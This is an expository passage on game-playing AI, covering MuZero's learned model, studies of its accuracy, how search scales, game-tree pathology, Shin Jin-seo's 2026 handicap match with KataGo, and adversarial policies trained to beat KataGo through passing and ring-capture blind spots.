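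Suppose White can take a pawn with the queen, but a black rook defends the pawn. Function h converts the last 100 board positions into s₀, and f gives each move a prior. The search then selects moves by nearly the same rule as AlphaZero. When it selects the queen capture, g computes s₁ from s₀ and the move, and f estimates s₁ at, say, +0.3 for White. On the next visit to this move, the search selects the rook's reply, g computes s₂ from s₁ and that reply, and f estimates s₂ at −0.9 for White. The average value of the queen capture falls from +0.3 to (0.3 − 0.9) / 2 = −0.3, and the search turns to other moves.

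The program never took a queen off a board. The numbers in s₂ do not have to record where the pieces stand, as long as f computes a low value for White from them. Each visit runs g and f at most once, so it takes about as much computation as a visit in AlphaZero.

Video games award points during play, so the backup step for these games adds the predicted points along a line to the value at its end, discounting by a factor of 0.997 per move. If g predicts 10 points for each of two moves and f gives the resulting state a value of 500, the line is worth 10 + 0.997 × 10 + 0.997² × 500 ≈ 517 points.

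### Training only what the search uses

MuZero learns from recorded games that it has played itself. For each training example, the program takes a position from a game, computes s₀, and feeds the next five moves actually played through the dynamics function one after another. It then adjusts all three functions together to reduce the loss

Σ (k = 0 to 5) [ℓᵖ(πₖ, pₖ) + ℓᵛ(zₖ, vₖ) + ℓʳ(uₖ, rₖ)] + c‖θ‖²

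Each ℓ measures the gap between a prediction and its target k moves later. As in AlphaZero, the target for the move probabilities p is the visit shares π, and the target for the value v is the result z. The target for the predicted reward r is u, the points actually scored. Board games need no reward term, because only the final result counts.

This loss does not train the network to reproduce the board or the screen. Earlier systems with learned models often tried to predict the whole next screen, and they lagged far behind programs with no model on Atari video games, a standard test. Schrittwieser and colleagues argue that such models use most of their capacity on irrelevant detail. MuZero's input for an Atari game includes 32 colour images of 96 × 96 pixels, or about 885,000 numbers, while its hidden state has 9,216 (6 × 6 × 256).

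The same training quickly teaches the policy to give illegal moves almost no probability, because they never occur in the recorded games. It also treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the value should stay at the final result if the search continues past the end.

### Results in board games and Atari

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, although its network had 16 main blocks of layers instead of 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that each pass through the dynamics function may add to the analysis of the position, because the hidden state carries earlier computation forward. Each program searched 800 positions per move, which took about a tenth of a second, so the results are weaker evidence about play at championship speed than AlphaZero's long match against Stockfish.

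On the 57 Atari games, researchers score a program so that 0 percent corresponds to random play and 100 percent to a human tester.

| Program | Learned model | Median score | Mean score | Frames of play used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | yes | 2,041% | 4,999% | 20 billion |
| R2D2, the previous best | no | 1,921% | 4,025% | 37.5 billion |
| MuZero Reanalyze | yes | 731% | 2,169% | 200 million |
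| LASER | no | 431% | not reported | 200 million |

MuZero Reanalyze learns more from each game by searching old positions again with its newest network, which produces fresh training targets without further play.

Despite its high averages, MuZero failed completely in some games. It scored below the human testers in six of the 57 games, and in Montezuma's Revenge it scored zero while the testers averaged 4,753. A player has to do many things right in that game before earning any points, and a model trained only on rewards, values and search results has little to learn from if the program never scores.

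MuZero's dynamics function also returns exactly one next state for each move, which suits chess and Go but not games of chance. This limits performance where events are random or partly hidden, and *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, by several of MuZero's designers, extends the method to such cases. In *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) adapted MuZero to tasks where the program cannot list every action, such as those with continuous controls, by having it search a sample of the actions.

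### More search in the learned model

Schrittwieser and colleagues tested whether longer searches, which rely more heavily on the learned model, would expose any flaws in it. They gave the trained MuZero and AlphaZero up to ten seconds per move in Go, about a hundred times as long as the searches used in training. MuZero played about as well as AlphaZero, which searched with the exact rules.

In Atari, by contrast, the scores of networks trained with 50 visits per move rose slightly up to about 100 visits, then levelled off and fell a little. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the model is less accurate for Atari than for Go. The policy alone already played well in Atari, which also left less room for search to help.

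Search mattered more during training. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers trained a similar network without search, using a standard method that learns directly from rewards. It learned more slowly than MuZero and finished with a much lower score. MuZero still learned to play effectively with only six visits per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, but more visits led to considerably higher scores.

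### Learning with two visits per move

With very few visits, AlphaZero's method can make play worse. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this kind of failure with three moves whose true values are 0, 0 and 1 and whose priors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A program that picks moves at random according to the priors scores 0.2 on average. A program that uses two visits to examine the two most probable moves, then plays the better one, never examines the third move and always scores 0.

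Their remedy is to choose the candidates partly by chance. The program adds a separate random number, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each move's prior and visits the moves with the highest sums. This is equivalent to drawing moves at random according to their priors, without repeats. In the example, two draws include the third move about 49 percent of the time, so a program that then plays the better of the two scores about 0.49 on average.

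To make the final choice, the program adds a scaled version of each visited move's value to the same sum and plays the move with the highest total. Without the values, the move with the highest sum would be a random draw from the policy. Adding them can only switch the choice to a move with a higher value, so the program is guaranteed to play at least as well on average as its policy alone, but only if the values are correct.

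With more visits, the program eliminates candidates in rounds. A search with 200 visits and 16 candidates has four rounds of about 50 visits and drops the worse half of the moves after each, so the last two moves receive about 46 visits each. Danihelka and colleagues also changed the training target. AlphaZero's target suppresses unvisited moves, while theirs assumes that an unvisited move is worth as much as the policy's average move.

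In Go on a 9 × 9 board, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer visits per move, while the new version learned reliably with two. Training with four visits was about 24 times as fast as with 200. On the full board, with 400 visits, the new version was at least as strong as MuZero.

Two visits cover about 2 percent of the opening moves on a 9 × 9 board. Searching so few moves improved the policy only slightly, but the gains added up over hundreds of millions of positions. The strongest play needed more search, and Danihelka and colleagues let every Go program use 800 visits per move when they measured its strength. In Ms. Pac-Man, two visits were enough both for learning and for playing in the test.

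### How accurate is the learned model?

A model with MuZero's training objective would be reliable for planning if it predicted the right total reward for any sequence of moves. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested this on two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and the Atari game Breakout. It compared the model's predicted rewards with those from the real simulator for the same sequences of moves. The predictions were very accurate for one or two moves, but the errors grew steadily as the sequences got longer, even for the moves MuZero itself preferred.

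The errors were larger for other moves. He and colleagues ranked all sequences of eight moves in Cart Pole, and all sequences of four moves in the other two tasks, by how likely MuZero was to play them. The model was less accurate for less likely sequences. Early in training, the models for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander were also very inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the program learned later, which makes it harder for search to discover them.

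He and colleagues then removed the policy's guidance from the search and replaced the value network with random play inside the model. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked somewhat in Cart Pole, but far less well than the same search with the real simulator. When they restored the policy's guidance, search did modestly better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but no better in Breakout.

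The priors save time in both AlphaZero and MuZero, but in MuZero they therefore also keep the search among moves for which the model is fairly accurate. If the policy gives a strong move a low probability, the move gets few visits, and the model is probably less accurate about what follows it.

He et al. speculate that the model helps mainly by giving the network a richer way to compute policies and values, and that planning with it adds little. This may be true of their three small tasks, but it is hard to reconcile with MuZero's results in Go, where it gained as much from longer searches as AlphaZero did.

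In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained small versions of MuZero on 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (in which five stones in a row win) and three Atari games. They added a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture. The decoded boards were still accurate after a few imagined moves but blurred after 20. The Atari pictures deteriorated faster, especially small moving objects, and in Breakout the decoder could not show the ball even before any imagined moves.

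In one Gomoku search, MuZero placed a stone on an occupied point, and in another line it let White complete five in a row after Black had already won. The boards decoded from these impossible positions were blurry, but White's late five in a row did not affect the value, which still favoured Black. Values generally stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game.

MCTS tolerates these errors partly because it averages value estimates, which lets opposite errors cancel. In Go, the error of a single value estimate grew with the number of imagined moves, but the average of 15 estimates along a line was much more accurate. Averaging made no significant difference in Pong, where the errors tended to be in the same direction. The Go and Gomoku programs kept improving with more visits, while scores in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man fell once the search reached thousands of visits.

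Guei and colleagues present this as an explanation of MuZero's superhuman play, but that claim goes somewhat beyond their evidence. Their networks were small and trained with 16 or 18 visits per move, and the board-game versions were rated only against similar networks. The experiments do show how a search can benefit from a model that is often wrong, as long as its errors are not all in the same direction.

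MuZero's results in Go, chess and shogi matter most for understanding how superhuman programs work. AlphaZero relied on fallible estimates of which moves to examine and who was winning, and MuZero reached the same strength while also predicting what each move leads to. In principle, with unlimited time, AlphaZero's search would converge on perfect play because it uses the real rules and the real results of finished games, whereas MuZero's would converge on the best play in its own model. Any errors in that model would remain however long it searched.

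## What more search buys, and how far play is from perfect

In practice, players stop searching after seconds or minutes, and the amount they examine before stopping varies enormously.

| Player | Positions per second | Time per move | Positions per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garry Kasparov (chess) | 2 | 3 minutes | 360 |
| KataGo in a 2026 match (Go) | 1,300 | 20 seconds | 26,000 |
| AlphaZero in its 2017 match (chess) | 80,000 | 1 minute | 4.8 million |
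| Stockfish 18 on the largest hardware (chess) | over 500 million | 1 minute | over 30 billion |

The figure for Kasparov is Schaeffer's estimate, and the one for KataGo comes from a newspaper, the Korea JoongAng Daily. Stockfish's speed comes from its developers, and the minute per move is included only for comparison.

The figures count different things. Stockfish counts every position its search reaches, including many that it dismisses after a few quick calculations. AlphaZero counts positions that go through a large neural network. The newspaper wrote that KataGo could consider 26,000 "variations", which are probably visits. A count for a human player covers deliberate calculation at most and leaves out the pattern recognition that suggests the moves. The table therefore doesn't rank the players by strength or by how much work they do, and amounts of search can only be safely compared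 within one program.

### Rating points per doubling

Several results from earlier sections can be compared by the Elo points a program gains when its computation doubles. A tenfold increase in computation is 3.3 doublings, and going from one visit to 400 is 8.6 doublings. Searching with a single visit amounts to playing the policy network's first choice.

| Comparison | Elo points per doubling |
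|---|---|
| Chess programs from 1957 to 2019, by computing power | 73 |
| The Deep Blue team's planning estimate, by speed | 60 |
| Leela Chess Zero, from policy alone to 400 visits | 66 |
| AlphaZero in chess, from policy alone to 400 visits | 80 |

The first figure also includes gains from better software. The last two are averages over a range of visits, and the first few visits may have helped much more than the last few. Still, the four figures are close together. At 73 points per doubling, a program needs about 45 times as much computation to gain 400 points.

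If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, as most experts believe, no amount of search can beat a perfect player, so the rating gains from more search must eventually level off. Finding where they level off requires a game in which perfect play is already known.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. MoHex, an older program, plays perfectly at these sizes, so Jones could set perfect play at zero on the rating scale and measure how far each network fell below it. On every board size, the best networks scored about evenly against MoHex.

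Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points until the network reached perfect play. Jones summarizes this as a rule that a player with twice the computation wins about two games in three. The Elo formula gives closer to 70 percent, since 500 points per tenfold increase is about 150 per doubling.

The two-thirds rule matches a toy game in which each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as the opponent wins two times in three. Jones wondered whether Hex might reduce to a similar game, with each player drawing strategies from a pool, but called the match serendipity on the evidence so far. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that networks for Connect Four and Pentago improve with computation in a similar way.

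Each extra row on the Hex board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. On the 9 × 9 board, training took a little under three hours on one graphics card. If the trend continued, a 13 × 13 board would take about 300 days on the same card, and a 19 × 19 board nearly 100,000 years. MoHex could not check play on these larger boards, because it plays perfectly only up to 9 × 9.

### Training instead of searching

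Jones also varied how much the finished networks searched during play, from one position per move to 512. On the 9 × 9 board, a network with ten times as much training needed about 15 times less search to play equally well. For example, a network that searches 30 positions per move plays about as well as one that searches 450 but had a tenth of the training. This trade-off holds until the search is down to a single position.

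Jones had expected computation during play to be much the cheaper of the two. His explanation is that a search only has to solve the position on the board, while training has to improve play in all the positions that might come up. Training, however, needs to happen only once. If the original training costs T and the original search costs s per move, the longer training uses less computation in total after n moves if

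10T + n · s/15 < T + n · s

which means that n must exceed about 9.6 · T/s. With three hours of training and one second of search per move on the same card, the break-even point is about 104,000 moves. A program for a single championship should search more, and one that serves thousands of players should train longer. The ratio of 15 to 10 comes from one small game and short searches, so it may be different in chess or Go.

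### How deeper search can make play worse

More search helped in all these measurements, but it doesn't always. Around 1980, the American computer scientist Dana Nau proved that in a certain class of game trees, minimax produces worse decisions the deeper it searches, as long as it stops before the end of the game and relies on an imperfect evaluation function. This became known as game-tree pathology.

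A small model shows how this happens. Every position has two legal moves and is either won or lost for the player to move, and the true results at the edge of the search are independent of one another. About 62 percent of positions are won, the share that stays the same from one level of the tree to the next. The evaluation function misjudges 10 percent of positions at every depth.

In a lost position, both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. A one-ply search calls the position won if it misjudges either of them, which happens 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent of the time. In a won position, the search errs only about 7 percent of the time, because a wrong score for the other move can offset a missed win. The overall error rate is 12 percent, worse than the 10 percent without search. Repeating the calculation gives 14 percent at two plies, 19 percent at four, 25 percent at six and 32 percent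 at eight. The error rate grows because each level picks the most favourable of several unreliable scores, so scores that are too high are more likely to be chosen.

Unlike in the model, neighbouring positions in chess tend to have the same result. A player who is a queen ahead usually has many winning moves, and the search goes wrong only if it misjudges all of them. If every won position in the model has two winning moves instead of one or two, the same evaluation function produces errors of at most 4 percent after two plies and 0.5 percent after four. In general, small errors in the model shrink with deeper search if fewer than half of the won positions have only one winning move.

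Second, evaluation in chess improves with depth. A deeper search resolves more captures and threats before estimating the position's value, and sometimes reaches checkmate, where no estimate is needed. These conditions hold in most chess positions, which is why greater speed made programs stronger for sixty years. They can fail in positions where only one move wins and the evaluation cannot distinguish it from the others.

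### Tests against exact answers

Chess tablebases make it possible to look for such failures. A program builds a tablebase by working backwards from every checkmate with a given set of pieces. It finds the positions from which a player can force one, and continues until it has a result for every position.

In 2022, Haque, Wei and Müller compared Leela's moves with tablebases. According to *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025), more training and deeper search both greatly increased the number of correct moves. But in some positions the network alone suggested the right move and a small search switched to a wrong one. Some endgames with only five pieces were far beyond Leela's strongest network, even with a deep search. Two decades earlier, two programs for the African board game Awari that people had assumed to be almost perfect turned out to play a correct move 82 and 87 percent of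 the time.

Husna and Müller ran their own test in Go, where exact answers exist only for small boards and special endgames. They used positions in which safe stones divide the board into small separate areas. An exact solver works out each area on its own and combines the results, which lets it solve endgames of more than 60 moves. They started with 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames. In each, White can win by half a point, but a single mistake loses the game. They got 126 more positions by having the solver play on from some of these problems, and another 371 from simplified versions of one problem. The table shows how often KataGo chose a correct move.

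| Positions | Small network alone | Small network, 100 visits | Large network alone | Large network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 book problems | 40% | 44% | 58% | 74% |
| 126 from perfect games | 78% | 84% | 94% | 98% |
| 371 simplified | 96% | 97% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The later sets are easier, partly because their positions often have four to ten winning moves. Husna and Müller also had KataGo play against the solver from winning positions, with KataGo using the large network and 500 visits per move. It kept the win in 90.8 percent of the games from the middle set. This is consistent with its high score on single moves, since a player who finds a correct move 98.3 percent of the time will find six in a row about 90 percent of the time.

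The researchers then doubled the number of visits ten times, from 100 to 102,400. The small network kept improving on the hard problems, but its success rate reached only about 60 percent. The large network's success rate rose at first and then fell. In one problem, the search settled on a winning move after 1,600 visits and later switched to a losing one. In another, only one move wins, and KataGo never estimated that move's chance of winning at more than 40 percent. After 25,600 visits, nearly all of the search was going to a losing move.

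KataGo's value estimates for the winning and losing moves in these problems were nearly the same. When estimates are this close, extra visits compare their errors more precisely. This resembles Nau's pathology, although KataGo averages its estimates instead of taking the minimax value. The problems are composed puzzles decided by half a point, so the failure rate in ordinary games must be much lower. But they are also quiet endgames with a few small areas left to settle, and a strong Go player would not expect the best program in the world to lose them.

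### Solved games

For a few games, researchers know the result of perfect play from the starting position. They distinguish three degrees of solution. A game is ultra-weakly solved if they know the result but not how to achieve it, as in Shannon's argument about chess with passing. A weak solution adds a practical strategy to achieve the result from the start, and a strong solution covers every position.

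Schaeffer's team weakly solved checkers in 2007, showing that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reported the same result for Othello, which has about 10²⁸ possible positions.

Takizawa's proof relied on an existing program, Edax, which searches with alpha-beta pruning. He first estimated the result of every position that could arise after ten moves. He used these estimates to select positions that would be enough to prove a draw from the start if all the estimates were right. He then repeated the selection for positions with 36 empty squares and solved those exactly on a supercomputer. Whenever an exact result contradicted an estimate, he selected more positions, until the proof was complete.

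A bad guess in this procedure wastes time but can't change the answer, like a bad guess about move order in alpha-beta search. Takizawa needed far fewer positions than earlier researchers had predicted. His final program looks up the proven results early in the game, uses Edax to calculate the rest, and never loses.

This method is too slow to solve chess. Even if alpha-beta's best-case saving applied to the 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal chess positions, a proof would have to cover roughly the square root of that number, about 2 × 10²², which would take Stockfish more than a million years at its highest speed.

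Go on a 9 × 9 board has about 10³⁸ legal positions and also remains unsolved, but KataGo has produced large opening books for it. These books store the results of very long searches for millions of positions. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) compares the latest book with the 2024 version, which held much less data. Most lines that the old book rated as draws are still rated as draws. Many moves that it rated slightly worse are now rated closer to a clear loss, and one suspect move now looks like a possible draw.

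Some evaluations flipped from winning to losing, though apparently only for positions deep in the tree. No major opening was refuted. The stability of the main lines is good evidence that they are draws, but not proof. The deep reversals show that KataGo can be confident and wrong even after a search far longer than any player uses in a game.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Nobody can compare KataGo with perfect play on the full 19 × 19 board, so the available evidence comes from games. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player, won two of three games against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026, ten years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

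Shin took Black with two handicap stones, and White received only half a point of komi. KataGo estimated this head start at about 18.5 points and Black's chance of winning at 99 percent. Shin said before the match that people cannot beat AI in an even game, but that three stones would give him the advantage. According to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, he had never beaten a program of similar strength in practice, even with two stones. The Korea Times reported that many experts would have considered one win a success.

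KataGo won the first game on 17 July. Shin planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead, but KataGo's second move was an unusual approach to one of his corners. Shin thought the move lost KataGo about a point but made a month of study useless, Son reported in the Korea JoongAng Daily. Shin later tried to split KataGo's white stones with his 103rd move, and the estimated advantage passed to KataGo for the first time. KataGo then captured five of his stones in the lower right. Shin resigned after 245 moves, about 29 points behind, with almost two hours left on his clock.

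In the second game, on 19 July, Shin led KataGo into a joseki (a known sequence of good moves in a corner) that he had memorized. It lasted more than 50 moves and settled a quarter of the board within minutes. This left less room for complications, but he still fought in the centre, cutting a large white group in two. His estimated winning chance fell to 89 percent at one point. He won by 4.5 points after 290 moves and said afterwards that he would not have dared to cut if short of time.

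The third game, on 21 July, was the most one-sided. Shin built up territory, avoided large battles and won by 11.5 points after 221 moves. The Korea Times wrote that his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95 percent, while Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다* put it at 99 percent throughout. The commentator and professional player Park Jung-sang praised Shin for knowingly accepting small losses to keep the position simple. Shin gave up about seven of his 18.5 points over the whole game.

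Three games are too few to measure Shin's chances precisely. In an interview with Lantz in *go lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse said that professionals win roughly 10 percent of their casual two-stone games against FineArt, another top program, at one minute per move. If Shin had a 10 percent chance of winning each game, his chance of winning at least two of three would be less than 3 percent. That figure rises to 22 percent if his chance in each game was 30 percent, and to 78 percent if it was 70 percent. The match therefore suggests that Shin did better than professionals do in those fast games, but it is consistent with a wide range of chances. Shin himself said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

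The time limits favoured Shin. He had five hours per game plus one 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move on four RTX 3090 graphics cards. In the second game, KataGo's roughly 145 moves took at most 48 minutes of about four hours and 50 minutes of play. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reported that KataGo had to stop computing while Shin was thinking. Without that rule it could have computed for up to six times as long, though much of the extra computing would have gone to replies Shin did not play.

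KataGo's style of play may have mattered as much. Against perfect play, every move loses for a player who starts two stones behind, so the stronger side has to choose moves that a weaker opponent is likely to answer badly. KataGo can learn to do this. In *KataGo new run*, its developer, lightvector, described training games in which a version with a large search played from behind against a version with a small one. The network received its side as an input and learned to play more aggressively as the stronger searcher.

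Morse said that the organizers had turned some of these features down for the match. But he also said that KataGo's strange second move in the first game would be extremely unlikely without them, so it is not entirely clear which settings were in use. Shin noticed that KataGo took no desperate risks when it was behind, which fits a program that models its opponent as playing as well as it does. Morse said the organizers may allow handicap settings and thinking on the opponent's time in a future match.

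The result therefore reflects KataGo's ability to make a strong human go wrong more than its distance from perfect play. Morse guessed that a perfect player would beat KataGo by less than one stone, or about 14 points, and probably by no more than seven or eight points. He based this on the very small swings in games that KataGo plays against itself. This is weak evidence, because both sides have the same blind spots and their games will not reveal errors that both make.

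Researchers have trained much weaker programs to beat KataGo by exploiting such blind spots. Morse said that these blind spots played no part in Shin's wins and that further training had fixed the best-known one. Shin had studied KataGo for months, but no report of the match describes him planning to exploit a blind spot.

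## How weak players were trained to beat a superhuman Go program

Shin Jin-seo needed a two-stone head start to win his match against KataGo. In 2022 and 2023, a team that included Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained programs that beat KataGo in nearly every game without a head start. Beginners can beat these programs, which are adversarial policies, players trained to beat one particular opponent, called the victim. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes two of them. One wins by getting KataGo to pass too early, and the other by capturing a large ring of its stones.

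### Training against a frozen opponent

When one side wins a self-play game with a trick, training teaches KataGo's network to avoid falling for it. Self-play therefore tends to remove weaknesses that are easy to find, and an idealized version provably converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But real training only covers positions that come up when KataGo plays itself, and the network can be badly wrong about positions that almost never arise in those games.

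Wang and colleagues froze KataGo, so that it could not learn from its losses, and trained a second program to beat it. This adversary plays ordinary legal moves. Its only special access is that it can run KataGo's network on any position, as can anyone who downloads KataGo. It starts from random weights, partly to steer training toward finding KataGo's weaknesses rather than producing a slightly stronger KataGo. Its network is also much smaller, and one evaluation takes about a fiftieth of the arithmetic that KataGo's strongest network needed.

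The training otherwise follows AlphaZero's method, but the adversary learns only from its own turns because its task is to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. At first it loses almost every game, so the results alone would teach it little. But like KataGo in training, it also has to predict details such as the final owner of each point, and it can learn from those predictions even when it loses.

### Searching with KataGo's own replies

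In ordinary MCTS, a program uses its own network to guess what the opponent will play. The adversary uses its own network only for its own turns. On KataGo's turns in the search, it samples a move from KataGo's policy network.

Suppose the adversary can set a trap that only one defensive move refutes, and KataGo's policy network gives that move a probability of 10 percent. The trap is worth +1 if it works and −1 if it fails. An ordinary search would concentrate on the defensive move and value the trap close to −1. The adversary's search predicts KataGo's replies from that network, so 90 percent of its visits go through replies that miss the defence, and it values the trap at 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8. The adversary therefore sets the trap, even though doing so would be a blunder against a good player.

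This model is nearly exact when KataGo plays without search. When KataGo searches, it often finds better moves than its policy network suggests, so the adversary underestimates it. A second form of the attack models KataGo exactly by running its entire search at each of its turns. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, that can take about 2.5 million evaluations for one move. The exact model helped an early version of the adversary, but the finished adversary did so well with the simpler model that the exact one brought no improvement in tests with up to 128 KataGo visits.

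### A curriculum of stronger victims

An untrained player would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and never discover what works. KataGo's developer has published networks from all stages of its training, so the researchers could start with weak ones. The ring-capturing adversary first faced an early network, as small as its own, that played without search. Whenever the adversary won more than half of its games, it moved on to a later network.

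After 11 networks, it had reached the strongest one. The researchers then gave KataGo two visits per move and doubled the number at each stage, up to 131,072. For these stages, they raised the threshold to 75 percent.

### Getting KataGo to pass

At the end of a Go game, human players agree on which stones are dead, remove them and count the score. A computer needs rules that work without agreement, and KataGo played under a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules. This version removes stones only inside areas the opponent provably controls and treats every other stone as alive. An empty area counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour.

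The first adversary builds a small territory in one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo surrounds them. A human would call these stones dead and KataGo far ahead. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. The scattered stones are still on the board, so most of KataGo's territory touches both colours and counts for neither player. The adversary's corner does count, so the adversary wins.

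This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search. Its training took 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the three in which it played on. After KataGo's last move, its network estimated its winning chance at above 99.5 percent and its lead at about 135 points on average, although it was one pass away from losing by about 86 points.

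One can object that this is a technicality, since a human referee would have given these games to KataGo. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these rules more often than under any other set, that it receives the rules as an input, and that they had switched off its optional settings for human-style play. KataGo therefore failed at the game it was set to play. But the failure is about when to stop, and is little evidence of whether KataGo can read a fight. A small amount of search also largely fixes it. The adversary's win rate fell to 15 percent when KataGo had eight visits per move, and it could not win at all against 32 or more. Even a short search can try a pass, follow it with the opponent's pass, and score the finished game under the actual rules.

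The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it had any legal move outside its own safe territory. The patched program was about as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it when both searched 2,048 positions per move. The passing adversary lost every game against the patched program. *Cyclic attack*, a page by FAR AI, the research organization where several team members work, explains that they added the patch to force the adversary to learn a more interesting attack.

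The patch created a new weakness. In a seki, a stand-off in which whoever moves first loses stones, the right move is often to pass, which the patched KataGo is not allowed to do. One adversary, which started from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, learned to set up such stand-offs. It beat the patched program this way but lost to the original.

### Capturing a ring of stones

A cyclic group is a set of connected stones that forms a ring around other stones. To get KataGo to build one, the second adversary places a few stones that look dead and lets KataGo surround them. The adversary then slowly surrounds KataGo's ring from the outside. The ring now lies between two sets of enemy stones, and KataGo's network keeps rating it as safe even though it will be captured unless it makes two eyes, captures some of the enemy stones or connects to a safe group.

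FAR AI's *Game analysis* follows one such game, in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary played poorly from the start, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 percent. At move 20 the adversary began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board, which was dead by normal standards. From move 74 it used these stones in an encirclement that took more than 100 moves.

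Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Analysis by the Go expert Kellin Pelrine suggests that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found the move. KataGo played elsewhere, after which nothing could save the ring, and it lost by 83.5 points.

In another game, with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo's estimates swung back and forth before the capture:

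| Move | KataGo's estimate of its own winning chance |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | under 1% |
| 254 | over 99% |
| 266 | under 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | under 1% |

The adversary captured the ring on move 273. More typically, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99 percent for most of the game and collapses a move or so before the capture.

The ring shape itself seems to cause the error. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, with the ring closed in one and broken in the other. The change did not affect which groups were alive, how many liberties they had or what the best moves were, yet many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the two positions very differently. The differences inside the network were concentrated in a few components of a late layer, but the researchers did not establish how these components produce the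 error.

Nobody programmed the adversary to build rings. Early in training, it won through various captures with no pattern that Pelrine could identify. After about 220 million training steps, it was luring KataGo into forming large groups that were nearly out of liberties. Only some of these groups were rings, and the strategy still failed when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. Rings became the adversary's main method after about 270 million steps, but it began to beat KataGo consistently at 4,096 visits only towards the end of its 545 million steps. Rings also take up space, and the adversary won only on boards of at least 12 by 12 points.

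### Win rates and cost

| Adversary | KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | original | 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 99.9% |
| Ring | patched | 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 100% |
| Ring | original | 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| Ring | patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Ring | original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |

Each row covers about 1,000 games, so chance could shift the two lower percentages by little more than one point. The results against the original KataGo show that the patch did not cause the ring weakness.

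Training the ring adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14 percent of the at least 15,881 used to train KataGo. A version with about half the adversary's full training won 94 percent of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The adversary trained on about a million games, less than 2 percent of KataGo's 57 million. Its training used more computation per game because KataGo had to search up to 131,072 positions for each of its moves in the later stages of that training.

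These costs are low for an attack on the strongest public Go program, but far more than a hobbyist would spend. The adversary was also trained to beat one fixed version of KataGo. KataGo beat it after further training on ring positions, though the researchers could retrain the adversary to win again.

### Why the adversary is not simply a better player

Wang, a novice at Go, beat the ring adversary by 65.5 points as White and 36.5 as Black, and the passing adversary by more than 250 points with either colour (records in FAR AI's *Human games*). The team also let the public play the ring adversary on the Go server KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked about 17 kyu, a novice's rank (kyu numbers fall as players improve, and stronger amateurs hold dan ranks).

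KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary, so no single rating scale can describe their relative strength. By the Elo formula, the adversary's 95.7 percent win rate puts it about 540 points above KataGo at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo is more than 600 points above the top-ranked human even with only 512 visits. Together, these figures would put the adversary over 1,100 points above the best human player, yet it loses to people who barely know the game.

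The human games were not an entirely fair test, because the adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict the human's replies. The researchers doubt that a correct model would have helped much, because the adversary did poorly even against some other versions of KataGo, including the early network from the first stage of its training. Pelrine's explanation is that this network often plays unnecessary defensive moves when it is far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these moves happen to save the ring.

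Other evidence points to a specific weakness. A stronger player should benefit from looking further ahead, but the adversary did no better with more than 600 visits per move and may have done worse. In four of ten sampled losses, it had a chance to capture KataGo's ring but let the ring escape. Playing strangely was not enough either. The researchers tried simple programs that played random moves near the edge, moved in a spiral or mirrored KataGo's moves. The edge player won 45 percent of its games as White against the original KataGo without search, but none of the simple programs worked well once KataGo had four visits per move.

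### Other Go programs, and a human attacker

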